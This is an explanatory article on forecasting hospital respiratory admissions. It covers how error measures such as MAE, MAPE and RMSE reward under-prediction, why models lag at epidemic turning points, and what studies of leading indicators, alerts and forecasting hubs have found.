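RMSE is lowest when the forecast is the mean, because moving the forecast away from the mean adds a squared bias and leaves the variance unchanged. MAE is lowest at the median, where demand is equally likely to turn out higher or lower than the forecast. Raising the forecast by one reduces the absolute error by one if demand is higher and increases it by one if demand is lower, so at the median the two effects balance. A few very busy weeks pull the mean up but hardly move the median, so a forecast that minimises MAE under-predicts on average.

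With MAPE, an error of one patient counts as 1/40 when demand is 40 but only 1/130 when demand is 130, so quiet weeks influence the score more than their probability warrants. In the example, weighting each outcome by the inverse of its size gives 40 admissions 51% of the total weight. The weighted median, which is the forecast that minimizes expected MAPE, is therefore 40. A hospital with a critical fractile of 0.75 should prepare for 130, which scores worst on all three measures.

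Stephan Kolassa, a forecasting researcher, made the general case in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020). In *Shortcomings of the MAPE*, Kolassa gives another explanation of why the MAPE favours low forecasts. If demand can't be negative, a forecast that is too low can never miss by more than 100%, while one that is too high can miss by any percentage. This can happen even when demand isn't skewed. For example, the mean roll of a die is 3.5, but a forecast of 2 has the lowest expected MAPE. Scott Armstrong pointed out the asymmetry about forty years ago, according to the International Institute of Forecasters.

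In an extreme example from *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset that averaged about 1. One forecaster knew the process behind the values and forecast the true mean each day, while a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The pessimist had a slightly lower MAE, 0.96 against 0.97, and a MAPE about 18 times lower. When the informed forecaster switched from the mean to the median, her MAE fell to 0.86, lower than the pessimist's. For MAPE, the best strategy was to forecast values close to zero. Gneiting therefore recommends telling forecasters in advance which measure will apply or which quantity, such as the mean or a quantile, they should report.

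Most hospital series are far less erratic. Kolassa also gives formulas for a lognormal distribution, a common model for positive quantities with a long upper tail. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of demand, the median is $e^{-\sigma^2/2}$ times the mean, and the forecast with the lowest MAPE is $e^{-3\sigma^2/2}$ times the mean.

| Uncertainty $\sigma$ | Lowest-MAE forecast, compared with the mean | Lowest-MAPE forecast, compared with the mean |
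|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (roughly 10%) | 0.5% lower | 1.5% lower |
| 0.3 (roughly 30%) | 4% lower | 13% lower |
| 0.5 (roughly 50%) | 12% lower | 31% lower |

Forecasts of a large emergency department's daily total have errors of around 10%, so the choice of measure biases them very little. The choice matters more for hourly arrivals, small units and forecasts several weeks ahead in an epidemic. If a small unit has no emergency admissions on six nights out of ten, the median is zero, and a forecast of no admissions every night has the lowest MAE. *What Is the Best Point Forecast?* (Rostami-Tabar, 2026) describes the same problem for products that seldom sell. It also notes that the measure used to train a model matters as well as the one used to judge it, because a model trained to minimise absolute error learns to forecast the median.

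Under-prediction can get worse when a hospital adds up forecasts for its wards. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives an example with two independent, strongly skewed series that each average 2. If these were admissions to two small wards, the forecast with the lowest MAPE would be 0.69 for each. The sum is 1.39, although the wards together average 4 admissions. Forecasting the total directly to minimize MAPE would give 2.67, which is still too low. Forecasts of the mean don't have this problem, because the ward means add up to the mean of the total.

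Some evidence also suggests that the choice of measure matters little in practice. In a large empirical comparison, *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* found only small differences in how measures ranked forecasting methods. *Forecasting and loss functions* reports little evidence that training methods on the measure used to evaluate them changes how they compare. So a hospital shouldn't expect a different model to win every time it switches from MAE to RMSE. But agreement between measures doesn't show that the winning model is unbiased. In the example of daily arrivals, the model that under-predicted on 80% of days scored best on both RMSE and MAE.

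### Natural and logarithmic scales

The scale used to measure errors also affects how much under-prediction counts. MAE and the WIS normally use the natural scale, on which an error is a number of patients. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) argues that analysts should also score the logarithms of forecasts and outcomes, because epidemics tend to grow by a percentage each week.

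If admissions start at $y_0$ and grow at a rate $r$ per week, they reach $y_0e^{rt}$ after $t$ weeks. With 100 admissions and a growth rate of 0.3, the outcome two weeks ahead is 182. A model that puts the growth rate 0.2 too low forecasts 122 and misses by 60, and one that puts it 0.2 too high forecasts 272 and misses by 90. In general, if the growth rate is wrong by $\epsilon$, the error from the low forecast is $e^{-\epsilon t}$ times the error from the high one. The natural scale therefore penalises underestimating growth less than overestimating it by the same amount. On the logarithmic scale, both forecasts miss by 0.4, which is the error in the growth rate multiplied by the number of weeks.

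The two scales also give different weight to different parts of a wave. Suppose a model forecasts 40 admissions for a week in which admissions double from 40 to 80, and later forecasts 500 for the peak week, when 400 patients come. The error at the peak is larger when measured in patients (100 against 40), but the error from missing the rise is larger when measured in logarithms (0.69 against 0.22).

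Bosse and colleagues found this pattern in seven models' forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 places, submitted to the European forecasting hub between March 2021 and December 2022. On the natural scale, the WIS penalised models heavily for predicting further growth after a peak and only lightly for missing an upswing from low numbers. After the researchers added 1 to each value and took logarithms, the penalties were more equal, though slightly higher for forecasts that were too low. The models mostly kept their order for a single date and place, but their average scores changed enough to alter the rankings. The hub's ensemble, which combines the models' forecasts, came first on both scales. The ILM-EKF model improved on the logarithmic scale because its over-predictions counted for less.

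In the ten-week example, the logarithmic scale separates forecasts that look equally good by MAE. The average absolute error in logarithms is 0.166 for persistence, 0.177 for the forecast that is always 27 too high and 0.220 for the one that is always 27 too low. The low forecast has a larger error than the high one because, with 100 admissions, a forecast of 73 is wrong by a larger ratio than a forecast of 127.

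Taking logarithms doesn't make a model trained on absolute error forecast any higher. The median of log demand is the logarithm of the median, so for any single date the same forecast is best on both scales. Taking logarithms does change how much each date counts and how forecasts that miss the median compare with each other. It can also give too much weight to very small numbers, since a rise from 2 admissions to 4 counts as much as a rise from 200 to 400 if 1 isn't added to each number first.

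Bracher and colleagues defend the natural scale because it gives most weight to the places and times with the most patients. That weighting makes sense for a hospital deciding how many beds to open at the peak, because each missing bed affects one patient whether the total is 100 or 400. The logarithmic scale is more useful for judging whether a model's forecasts would have shown a rise early. Bosse and colleagues recommend reporting both.

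### Sixty counties in Pennsylvania

In *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs*, Makkuni and Joshi (2026) measured both average error and bias. They forecast the number of people in hospital with COVID-19 in 60 of Pennsylvania's 67 counties, leaving out seven with missing or irregular data. They ranked the counties by average hospitalisations between March 2020 and January 2022 and divided them into low-, mid- and high-volume groups of 20. Each week, every model used the previous eight weekly values to forecast the next one.

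They compared seven methods:

- Persistence repeated the latest value.
- The autoregressive model, AR(1), predicted each value from the one before it.
- Exponential smoothing estimated the current level and trend, then extended the trend in a straight line.
- ARX added three indicators to AR(1): intensive care beds, patients on ventilators, and Google searches for loss of smell or taste.
- GPT-5, a large language model (LLM) that OpenAI released in August 2025, received the eight numbers and replied with a forecast.
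- Hybrid ARX used GPT-5 to predict next week's values of the three indicators, then gave them to an ARX model.
- Hybrid regression relied on the predicted indicators alone, without past hospitalisations.

Makkuni and Joshi measured bias by the mean percentage error (MPE), the average of the errors, each taken as a percentage of the actual value. They used the same sign convention as here, so a negative MPE means under-prediction.

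| Method | MAPE, low volume | MAPE, mid volume | MAPE, high volume | MPE, low volume | MPE, mid volume | MPE, high volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | **23.8%** | 22.7% | 17.9% | +1.1% | +0.4% | +0.6% |
| AR(1) | 32.4% | 26.9% | 20.1% | +9.5% | +0.9% | −0.9% |
| Exponential smoothing | 26.5% | **22.5%** | **15.5%** | −0.6% | −4.4% | −5.4% |
| ARX | 35.7% | 31.2% | 26.1% | +8.6% | +3.6% | +4.1% |
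| GPT-5 alone | 25.4% | 22.6% | 19.6% | +2.5% | +1.0% | −1.7% |
| Hybrid ARX | 31.2% | 24.9% | 18.8% | +5.2% | −0.4% | −2.7% |
| Hybrid regression | 39.9% | 38.2% | 25.8% | +8.3% | +10.7% | +3.4% |

In high-volume counties, exponential smoothing had the lowest MAPE and also the strongest tendency to under-predict. It had a lower MAPE than persistence in 17 of the 20 counties and under-predicted in all 20, by amounts ranging from 2.3% in Montour County to 9.3% in Bucks County.

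In Philadelphia, exponential smoothing was more biased than persistence but had a smaller average error because its errors varied less. Its percentage errors averaged −4.2% with a standard deviation of 9.3 points, compared with +0.4% and 17.0 points for persistence. The mean squared percentage error is therefore about 4.2² + 9.3² = 104 for exponential smoothing, of which bias makes up only a sixth, and 0.4² + 17.0² = 289 for persistence.

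A likely cause of the bias is that the model extrapolates in a straight line. If the number of patients grows from 100 to 150 and then to 225, a straight line through the first two values predicts 200, which is 25 too low. If it falls from 225 to 150 and then to 100, the line predicts 75, again 25 too low. The line overshoots near the peak, but the forecasts can still be too low on average if the wave has long periods of percentage growth and decline. Makkuni and Joshi did not test this explanation.

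They also tested whether the forecasts rose and fell on time by finding the shift, in weeks, at which predicted changes best matched actual ones. Exponential smoothing and GPT-5 trailed the data by one week in every county. The other models trailed by 0.84 to 1.21 weeks on average. The researchers left out persistence because it trails by a week by definition. Exponential smoothing had the highest average correlation at its best shift, 0.87, but persistence would have scored a perfect 1, so a high correlation doesn't show that a model anticipated changes.

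Hybrid ARX, however, matched the timing of the data in Berks County, with a correlation of 0.80, and ARX did so in Philadelphia, with 0.65. In Wayne County, ARX appeared to be four weeks ahead, but the correlation of 0.29 was too weak to rely on.

The differences in MAPE are less certain than the ranking suggests. In high-volume counties, the standard deviation between counties was 4.2 points for exponential smoothing and 2.7 for persistence, so the two ranges overlap. Comparing the methods within each county is more informative. Winning in 17 of 20 counties would be unlikely by chance if the counties were independent, but they were not, because the same COVID-19 waves passed through all of them. The results are best read as strong evidence about a single state during the COVID-19 epidemic.

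A single county can also distort a group average. In Westmoreland County, ARX had a MAPE of 84% and an MPE of +70%, with an enormous spread that suggests a few extreme forecasts. Without that county, ARX's average MPE in the high-volume group drops from +4.1% to +0.7%.

A bias near zero is harder to interpret when it is expressed as a percentage. In the ten-week example, persistence has a mean error of −1 admission but an MPE of +1.1%, because its over-predictions come when actual numbers are lower. In Pennsylvania, persistence could therefore still have under-predicted the number of patients on average, despite its small positive MPE. This effect raises the MPE, so it can't explain the negative MPE of exponential smoothing.

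The target was a 14-day average, reported weekly. Each value shares half its days with the previous one, so the series is smoother and easier to forecast than a daily bed count. If the first week's counts are known, a forecast that is 5% too low for the average is about 10% too low for the new week. An average of the past 14 days also trails the daily count by about a week, so a model one week behind the average is roughly two weeks behind the daily count.

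The models gave no prediction intervals, so a hospital could not have used them to staff for a chosen quantile of demand. Makkuni and Joshi also averaged the bias over all weeks, so their result doesn't show how much of the under-prediction came during surges. GPT-5 did about as well as the simple methods, though later language models may do better.

### Correcting the bias afterwards

A known bias is easy to remove. If a model always forecasts 27 admissions too few, managers can add 27 and have a perfect forecast. More generally, subtracting the mean error removes the squared bias from the MSE and leaves the variance. If the bias in Philadelphia had been constant and known, correcting it would have cut the root mean squared percentage error of exponential smoothing from 10.2% to 9.3%, compared with 17.0% for persistence. A steady model with a constant bias can therefore be better than an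 erratic, unbiased one, as long as someone corrects the bias.

The correction has to be estimated from past errors, and their average is uncertain. If errors are independent with variance $\sigma^2$ and bias $b$, correcting with the average of $n$ past errors gives an MSE of $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2/n$, compared with $\sigma^2 + b^2$ without correction. The correction therefore lowers the MSE only if $n$ is greater than $\sigma^2/b^2$. By this rule, exponential smoothing would need five weeks of past errors in Philadelphia, about nine in Bucks County, and nearly five years in Montour County, where the bias was small and the errors erratic. Real forecasts would need more, because errors in neighbouring weeks tend to be similar.

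Pooling counties gives more data for estimating bias, but the bias differs between counties. Raising every forecast by 5.7% would cancel the average bias of exponential smoothing in high-volume counties. In Clarion County, a low-volume county where the method's forecasts were already 5.8% too high, the same correction would make them about 12% too high. A hospital should estimate the bias from its own records, separately for each forecast horizon.

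Correcting the bias can also make a model look worse. In the example with 40, 60 or 130 admissions, raising the forecast from 60 to 76.7 eliminates the mean error but increases the MAE from 30 to 35.6. An analyst who accepts only changes that reduce MAE would reject the correction, even if the hospital needs a forecast of the mean.

A bias that changes with the phase of a wave is much harder to correct than a constant one. Bosse and colleagues show that the European hub's combined forecasts for Germany failed to predict the upswing in COVID-19 cases in July 2021 and overshot around a later peak. No constant correction could have fixed both errors. An analyst could instead base the correction on only the latest errors, but at a turning point these come from the phase that is ending. They are also older at longer horizons, since the error of a four-week forecast is known only after four weeks.

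In the ten-week example, suppose the analyst corrects each persistence forecast by subtracting the average of its last three errors. In week 5, this raises the forecast by 13 admissions and reduces the shortfall from 50 to 37. By week 7, the last three errors average −43, so the correction raises the forecast from 240 to 283. Only 230 patients come, so the error grows from +10 to +53.

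## Why do models with good average scores miss turning points, and can anyone forecast them?

Many models' forecasts change direction only after demand does. The forecasts are then too low while demand grows and too high while it declines, but the overall bias and average error show little of this. Better models can react sooner, but some turning points leave no trace in the data beforehand, so no model can forecast them from those data.

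### How far behind a late forecast falls

Suppose admissions double every two weeks, which means that they grow by a factor of √2, or 1.41, each week. A persistence forecast for next week is then 1/1.41 = 71% of the actual number, or 29% too low. Two weeks ahead, it is 50% too low. If demand doubles every $d$ weeks, the relative error at a horizon of $h$ weeks is:

$$\frac{F-A}{A} = 2^{-h/d}-1$$

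| Doubling time | One week ahead | Two weeks ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | −50% | −75% | −94% |
| 2 weeks | −29% | −50% | −75% |
| 4 weeks | −16% | −29% | −50% |

A reporting delay has the same effect as a longer horizon. If the latest complete count is a week old, a forecast for next week has to project two weeks ahead. When the count is doubling every two weeks, that makes the forecast 50% too low instead of 29%.

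In the ten-week example, persistence has a mean error of only −1 because its errors nearly cancel. Its forecasts are on average 35 too low during the growth in weeks 3 to 6 and 32.5 too high in weeks 7 to 10. Adding 35 to every forecast would remove the average shortfall during growth, but it would raise the MAE from 27 to 40 and make the forecasts for weeks 7 to 10 too high by 67.5 on average.

A model can have the lowest average error over a year and still perform badly at a turning point. Suppose one model's forecasts of weekly admissions are off by 8 in 48 ordinary weeks and by 50 in the four weeks around a turning point. Another model's are off by 10 in ordinary weeks and by 30 around the turning point. The first has an MAE of 11.2 and the second 11.5, so the first ranks higher even though its errors are 20 admissions larger around the turning point, when the hospital most needs a good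 forecast.

### Why models trail the data

An autoregressive model forecasts demand from a weighted sum of its recent values. In the simplest version, the forecast lies between the latest value and the long-run average, so it can lag even further behind a turn than persistence does. The ten weeks of admissions average 153. If the model assumes that 80% of the latest week's gap from that average will remain, its forecast for week 6 is 153 + 0.8 × (190 − 153) = 183, compared with 190 from persistence and 240 actual admissions.

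Smoothing removes random variation but adds further delay. Suppose a forecast gives a weight of $\alpha$ to the latest count and $1-\alpha$ to the previous forecast. If demand rises by $b$ each week, the forecast settles $b/\alpha$ below the actual value. With a rise of 20 a week and a weight of 0.5, it is 40 too low, compared with 20 for persistence. Refitting a model to recent weeks doesn't solve the problem at once, because just after a turning point most of those weeks came before it.

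McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, found this pattern in forecasts of COVID-19 case rates for 306 US hospital regions. Their autoregressive model used the latest rate and the rates one and two weeks earlier, and they refitted it to the most recent 21 days each time. The model was competitive with many of the leading models in the US forecasting hub, but its median forecasts tended to be too low during upswings and too high during downswings. The researchers describe this as fairly typical of all forecasters.

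Hospital data add a further delay, because patients are admitted some time after infection. If the delay averages ten days and infections start to double every two weeks, infections will have grown by 64% before admissions start to rise. Some of the people who will be admitted next week are therefore already infected, so an earlier signal could in principle reveal those infections.

Incomplete counts can also hide a rise. Suppose true cases grew by 20% last week, but only 80% of that week's reports have arrived. The data then show 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of the previous week's count, an apparent fall of 4%. Researchers who test models on the final, corrected data miss this problem. McDonald and colleagues found that using final data instead of the data available at the time improved average scores by up to 10% and changed the ranking of models. One indicator from insurance claims added almost nothing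 with the data available at the time, but was among the best with final data.

### Extending the trend

A model can react sooner by assuming that recent growth will continue, but it then tends to overshoot the peak. The table shows two methods applied to the ten-week example, assuming steady admissions of 100 beforehand. The trend forecast starts from the latest value and adds the latest weekly change once for each week ahead.

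| | Persistence, one week ahead | Trend, one week ahead | Persistence, two weeks ahead | Trend, two weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 27 | 18 | 50 | 48 |
| Mean error, all weeks | −1 | +2 | −4 | +12 |
| Mean error, weeks 3 to 6 | −35 | −12.5 | −57.5 | −37.5 |
| Mean error, weeks 7 to 10 | +32.5 | +17.5 | +47.5 | +67.5 |
| Largest over-prediction | +50 | +60 | +100 | +160 |

One week ahead, the trend forecast is clearly better on average. Two weeks ahead, the two methods have almost the same MAE, but their errors differ. Persistence leaves the hospital with a larger capacity shortage during growth, while the trend forecast predicts 340 admissions for a week that has 180.

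Reich, Wang and colleagues (2023) give a real example of overshoot in *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator*. They forecast daily COVID-19 admissions in California and Massachusetts up to 28 days ahead, using one model with past admissions alone and two that added case counts, by report date or by test date. On 3 January 2022, Massachusetts had 339 admissions, and cases had quadrupled in three weeks. The model with cases by test date forecast 1,559 admissions for 31 January, 4.6 times the 3 January number. The model with cases by report date forecast 433, and the one without cases forecast 441. Admissions peaked at 495 on 13 January and fell to 198 by the end of the month, below all three models' 80% prediction intervals.

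Those few weeks decided the overall ranking. The Massachusetts model that used cases by test date was more accurate than the other two models in 13 of the 15 weeks around this wave, but its errors in the remaining two weeks were so large that it scored worst over the whole test. Although an average can hide errors at turning points, those errors can also be large enough to determine it. Scoring on the natural scale penalises overshooting at a peak so heavily that choosing models by average error tends to favour those that react cautiously.

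### Why an ensemble can react late

Forecasting hubs often combine models by taking the median of their forecasts. The median changes little when only one or two models predict a rise, even if they are right. For example, on 12 July 2021, near the start of California's delta wave, Reich and colleagues' three main models predicted 319, 458 and 699 admissions for 9 August. The actual number was 976. Taking the median would have given a forecast of 458, although 699 was closer.

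The same rule would have helped in Massachusetts six months later, when the forecasts were 433, 441 and 1,559 and the outcome was 198. The median forecast, 441, was much closer to the outcome than the mean, 811. Using the median protects against false alarms, but it also delays a correct alarm until about half the models predict the same thing.

An ensemble can respond faster by giving more weight to models that have just performed well. In *A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling*, Temfack and Wyse (2025) combined two epidemic models and updated their weights with each new observation, based only on how well each model had predicted it. In Irish influenza data, the weights shifted towards the more responsive model when transmission changed quickly. Reweighting helps the ensemble react faster once a change appears in the data, but it can't anticipate the change.

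### Can anyone foresee the start of a surge?

A common defence of models that forecast turning points too late is that nobody could have done better. Temfack and Wyse support this with a simulated epidemic in a population of 50,000. The transmission rate dropped on day 41, stayed low until day 80 and then almost tripled by day 93. Their models used daily cases up to day 79 to forecast the next 21 days.

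None of the three forecasts predicted the surge. The first came from a Hawkes model, in which each case raises the expected number of later cases by an amount that fades over time. The second came from an SEIR model, which follows people as they move from susceptible to exposed, infectious and finally removed. The third was a weighted combination of the two. Their RMSEs ranged from 15.0 to 16.5 cases a day, compared with about 3.5 in a simulation where the epidemic was steadily declining.

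By design, nothing in the first 79 days depended on the later rise in transmission, so no one could have predicted it from the case counts for those days. This proves that a surge can be impossible to predict from past counts, but not that real surges usually are. A hospital may also know the time of year, that a new variant is spreading abroad, or that schools are about to reopen.

Some turning points depend on decisions that people have not yet made when the forecast is issued. Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, used language models to estimate how people in France would change their contacts in response to infections and restrictions. They put these estimates into an epidemic model and forecast COVID-19 admissions up to four weeks ahead from 13 dates in autumn 2020. The average weighted interval score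 (WIS, where lower is better) was 1,298, compared with 2,443 when they used contacts estimated from mobility data and at least 3,047 for three statistical methods.

The model had the best average score, but its largest errors were in forecasts from the weeks of 12 and 26 October, just before the effects of the second national lockdown. It assumed that existing policy would continue, so it overestimated contacts by 51% and 38% and predicted too many admissions. When Mao and colleagues supplied the policies that France later adopted, the model reproduced the course of the epidemic. A forecast of a surge may even lead a government to prevent it. For turning points caused by policy changes, separate forecasts with and without new restrictions serve a hospital better than one forecast that assumes no change.

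### Leading indicators

If infections rise before admissions, an indicator that tracks infections more directly might show the start of a surge. Reich and colleagues argue that such an indicator must correlate strongly with admissions, reliably change before they do, and keep the same relationship with them over time. Case counts met only the first condition. In Massachusetts, admissions rose after cases in spring 2021 and before them in summer 2022. In California, admissions rose before cases in October 2021 and several weeks after them in spring 2022.

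Changes in testing help to explain why the lead of cases over admissions shifted. More people tested themselves at home, so fewer infections reached the official counts, while hospitals sometimes found infections in patients admitted for other reasons. Over the whole period, cases by test date led admissions by only three or four days, and cases by report date led by one day at most. In January 2022, cases in Massachusetts peaked five days before admissions. On 3 January, neither had peaked, so the case data used by a model relying on cases showed no sign of the coming peak.

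Cases by test date helped at the start of California's delta wave, when the model using them forecast 699 admissions and the other two forecast 458 and 319. But over the full test, from June 2021 to May 2022, models that used case data were no more accurate than the model without it. Reich and colleagues also used final data, which forecasters would not have had at the time. Since the latest few days of cases by test date are usually incomplete, the advantage would probably have been smaller for anyone forecasting a rise as it happened.

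McDonald and colleagues tested five indicators of case rates between June and December 2020, mostly using the data available on each forecast date. Three came from insurance claims, one from a survey asking people whether they knew someone ill nearby, and one from Google searches about loss of smell or taste. All five improved overall accuracy somewhat, but mainly when cases were flat or falling. When cases were growing by at least 25% a week, only the search indicator beat the autoregressive model on average.

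The result for Google searches is also the hardest to apply. In 2020, Google published its search data at least a week late, but the researchers used the data with no delay because the delay was not inherent in search data. They tested the other four indicators with realistic delays. The test therefore shows that searches contained useful early information, but not that a forecaster in 2020 could have used it in time.

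Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 Hospitalizations Forecasts Using Internet Search Data*, used search data to forecast hospital admissions directly. Their model, ARGO, combined 11 search terms with past admissions, cases and vaccination rates, and they refitted it to the latest 56 days. Searches led admissions by 4 days ("loss of smell") to 21 days ("sinus"). The table shows the MAE for weekly US admissions in 2021.

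| Method | One week ahead | Two weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ARGO | 2,897 | 9,436 |
| Autoregression | 4,726 | 10,957 |
| US hub ensemble | 6,302 | 10,856 |
| Persistence | 7,033 | 13,634 |

ARGO's advantage over the best alternative falls from 39% one week ahead to 13% two weeks ahead, as expected when most of the selected searches lead by nine days or less. Wang and colleagues report that the other methods lagged behind the data, while ARGO captured the peaks in April and September and the rise in December, though its two-week forecasts overshot between August and September. They ran ARGO in retrospect, while the hub teams had forecast in real time, so the comparison probably favors ARGO. The gain over autoregression can't be attributed to searches alone, because ARGO also used cases and vaccination rates.

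Wastewater data is attractive because infected people shed virus whether or not they take a test, so changes in testing habits don't distort the signal. The signal would still need to lead admissions by a stable interval, and results would need to arrive promptly. Better average accuracy would not be enough to show that wastewater data helps when demand begins to rise.

### Recognising a rise that has begun

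A hospital that can't forecast a surge may still be able to detect it quickly. The speed of detection depends partly on the hospital's size. If weekly admissions average 100 and vary only by chance, their standard deviation is about 10. An alert at 120, two standard deviations above the average, would give a false alarm about once a year. In the ten-week example, 110 admissions in week 3 would not trigger the alert, but 140 in week 4 would.

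A hospital a tenth of the size has a standard deviation of about 3 and would need to set its alert at around 16 admissions. It would have 14 admissions in week 4 and 19 in week 5, so its alert would come a week later than the larger hospital's. A lower threshold would give earlier warning but more false alarms. Even the larger hospital has only two weeks between its alert and the peak, which is too little time if preparing a ward takes three.

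Henríquez, Báez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Seasonal Peaks of Pediatric Respiratory Infections Using an Alert-Based Model*, developed a system of staged alerts for four hospitals in Santiago, Chile. It smooths daily admissions of children with acute respiratory infections and follows the shape of the curve:

1. The onset alert comes when admissions are rising at an increasing rate and exceed a minimum level.
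2. The acceleration alert marks the time when growth is speeding up fastest. The system then forecasts the date of the peak, using the usual interval between this alert and past peaks together with a seasonal epidemic model.
3. The inflection alert comes when admissions are rising fastest and growth is about to slow. Only then does the system forecast the height of the peak.

This order suits the decisions hospitals make. They can start arranging staff and beds once they have an approximate date, and decide how many beds they need a little later. The staff who helped design the system preferred a few reliable forecasts of the height to noisy daily updates.

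In six seasons between 2017 and 2024, leaving out 2020 and 2021, the system gave an average of 34 to 43 days' notice, depending on the hospital. The average error in the date was 9 to 15 days, but the largest was 31. The results for 2023 show how much harder it was to forecast the height:

| Hospital | Actual peak | Forecast two weeks before | Forecast one week before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luis Calvo Mackenna | 20 a day, 8 June | 10 a day, 13 June | 16 a day, 11 June |
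| Exequiel González Cortés | 20 a day, 10 June | 9 a day, 5 June | 17 a day, 20 June |
| Félix Bulnes Cerda | 13 a day, 15 June | 4 a day, 24 June | 13 a day, 29 June |
| Roberto del Río | 11 a day, 21 June | 8 a day, 25 May | 9 a day, 28 May |

Two weeks before the peak, all four forecasts of its height were too low, three of them by at least half, and every actual value fell outside the stated range. Smoothing may explain part of the shortfall, since the system is meant to predict sustained pressure rather than a single busy day. At Roberto del Río, the system forecast a peak date that had already passed, which could have led managers to think the worst was over.

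The forecast dates should also be compared with a simple baseline. All seven peaks that the researchers list for 2023 and 2024 fell between 8 and 26 June. Guessing 17 June every time would have missed by an average of 6 days, while the forecasts made two weeks before each peak missed by an average of 14 days. The 17 June date was chosen with hindsight, but it shows that the calendar alone can predict much of the timing when a wave comes every winter. In 2024, after Chile had introduced an immunisation against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), the predicted peaks for two hospitals were about three weeks too late.

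### Foreseeing the peak during growth

Forecasters know that a growing wave must eventually slow, because people become immune or change their behaviour, but they may not be able to tell how high it will go. If admissions start at 100 a week, growth rates of 0.2 and 0.4 per week lead to 223 and 495 weekly admissions after four weeks, and early data may fit both rates.

Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, proposed a correction called epimodulation, which imitates the loss of susceptible people as an epidemic grows. It multiplies the original forecast $\hat y_k$ for week $k$ by a number between 0 and 1:

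$$\tilde y_k = \hat y_k\, e^{-\theta(\hat y_1+\dots+\hat y_k)}$$

The more patients the original model predicts, the more the correction lowers its forecast. The strength of the correction, $\theta$, is the value that would have given past forecasts the smallest squared error. In the ten-week example, the trend forecast made in week 6 is 290 for week 7 and 340 for week 8. With $\theta = 0.001$, the correction lowers these to 217 and 181, close to the actual 230 and 180. But in week 4, when 140 patients come, the same correction makes the forecast worse by lowering it from 120 to 106.

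Epimodulation reduced the mean absolute error (MAE) of three statistical methods for forecasting US hospital admissions. For COVID-19, MAE fell by 8% to 13% overall and by 19% to 23% during the omicron wave of early 2022. For influenza, it fell by 18% to 23% overall and by 24% to 28% in the winter of 2022–23. Epimodulation also improved the COVID-19 hub's ensemble by 5% overall and by 10% in the weeks before and during peaks. Most of the benefit came at longer horizons. One week ahead, COVID-19 forecasts improved by 6% at most, and one of the three methods got slightly worse.

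These gains are worthwhile, but they don't prevent missed surges. Epimodulation can only lower a forecast, so it can't add growth that the original model missed. It also requires data from an earlier wave, and in a first wave $\theta$ stays at zero until growth begins to slow. Gibson and colleagues evaluated the corrected forecasts by MAE and WIS, so a hospital for which shortages are worse than surpluses would need to check separately whether the corrected forecasts fall short more often while admissions are rising.

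Another way to forecast a peak is to combine a neural network with an epidemic model. *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting* (Su, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents EpiNode, which separates past data into a trend, a seasonal pattern and the remaining variation. A neural network uses these parts to estimate how fast people catch the disease, recover and lose immunity, and an epidemic model turns the estimates into a forecast. The researchers compared EpiNode with other methods on three years of weekly data on influenza-like illness in a US region, using roughly the first 70% for training. The table gives selected results, with the whole population counted as 1.

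| Model | RMSE | Error in peak date | Error in peak height |
|---|---|---|---|
| EpiNode | 0.0093 | 0 weeks | −0.018 |
| KAN-ODEs | 0.0209 | 28 weeks late | −0.055 |
| ARIMA | 0.0216 | 28 weeks late | −0.057 |
| LSTM | 0.0224 | 3 weeks late | −0.038 |
| EINN-SEIRm | 0.0425 | 3 weeks late | −0.018 |

KAN-ODEs, a neural network that learns how a series changes over time, had the second-lowest RMSE but placed the peak more than half a year late. EINN-SEIRm, which builds epidemic equations into a neural network, had twice that RMSE but came much closer to the peak's height and date. However, the date it predicted varied by about 13 weeks between runs. Five methods placed the peak exactly 28 weeks late, which suggests that their forecasts never produced a recognisable wave and reached their highest value at the end of the test.

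Su and colleagues explain that errors in estimated growth build up over the forecast and become larger near turning points. A model that overestimates growth predicts the peak too early, and one that dampens transmission too much predicts it too late. EpiNode avoided both errors here, but influenza returns every winter, and the model extends the seasonal pattern by repeating it. The result is good evidence that a model can predict a seasonal peak, but much weaker evidence about a new variant or an unexpected surge. EpiNode also gives no prediction interval.

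### What wide intervals can and cannot do

When a turning point can't be foreseen, a forecast should at least show that demand might change. In Temfack and Wyse's simulated surge, all three models missed the rise, yet their 95% intervals contained the number of cases on every forecast day. The intervals showed that a surge was possible, though not that it was about to happen. They were wide because the models allowed transmission to drift up or down by an increasing amount.

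A hospital can't prepare fully for everything inside such an interval. Suppose there is a 90% chance that next month's weekly admissions will stay near 100 and a 10% chance that they will reach about 200. A hospital with a critical fractile of 0.75 should still staff for about 100, because the surge affects only the top tenth of the distribution. But the forecast can justify cheap, reversible preparations, such as agreeing which operations to postpone and which nurses to call in if a surge comes. If an early indicator then raises the chance of a surge from 10% to 30%, the 0.75 quantile jumps to about 200, and the hospital should open the extra beds.

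## How did respiratory admission forecasts do when demand rose and fell?

Forecasts of respiratory admissions are usually more accurate than repeating the latest count, but they tend to be least reliable when admissions change quickly. Much of the evidence comes from forecasting hubs, where teams all forecast the same dates, so their models are easy to compare. The teams also submit their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, so hindsight can't make the models look more accurate than they are, as it can in a retrospective test.

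The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) combine the submissions to FluSight, their influenza hub, into a median ensemble, which they use in public forecasts. The ensemble has done well on average. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten seasons and found that the ensemble was among the top forecasts in every one, while no single type of model was consistently best. The forecasts were for influenza-like illness visits in the first six seasons and for hospital admissions only in the last four.

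### The surge of December 2025

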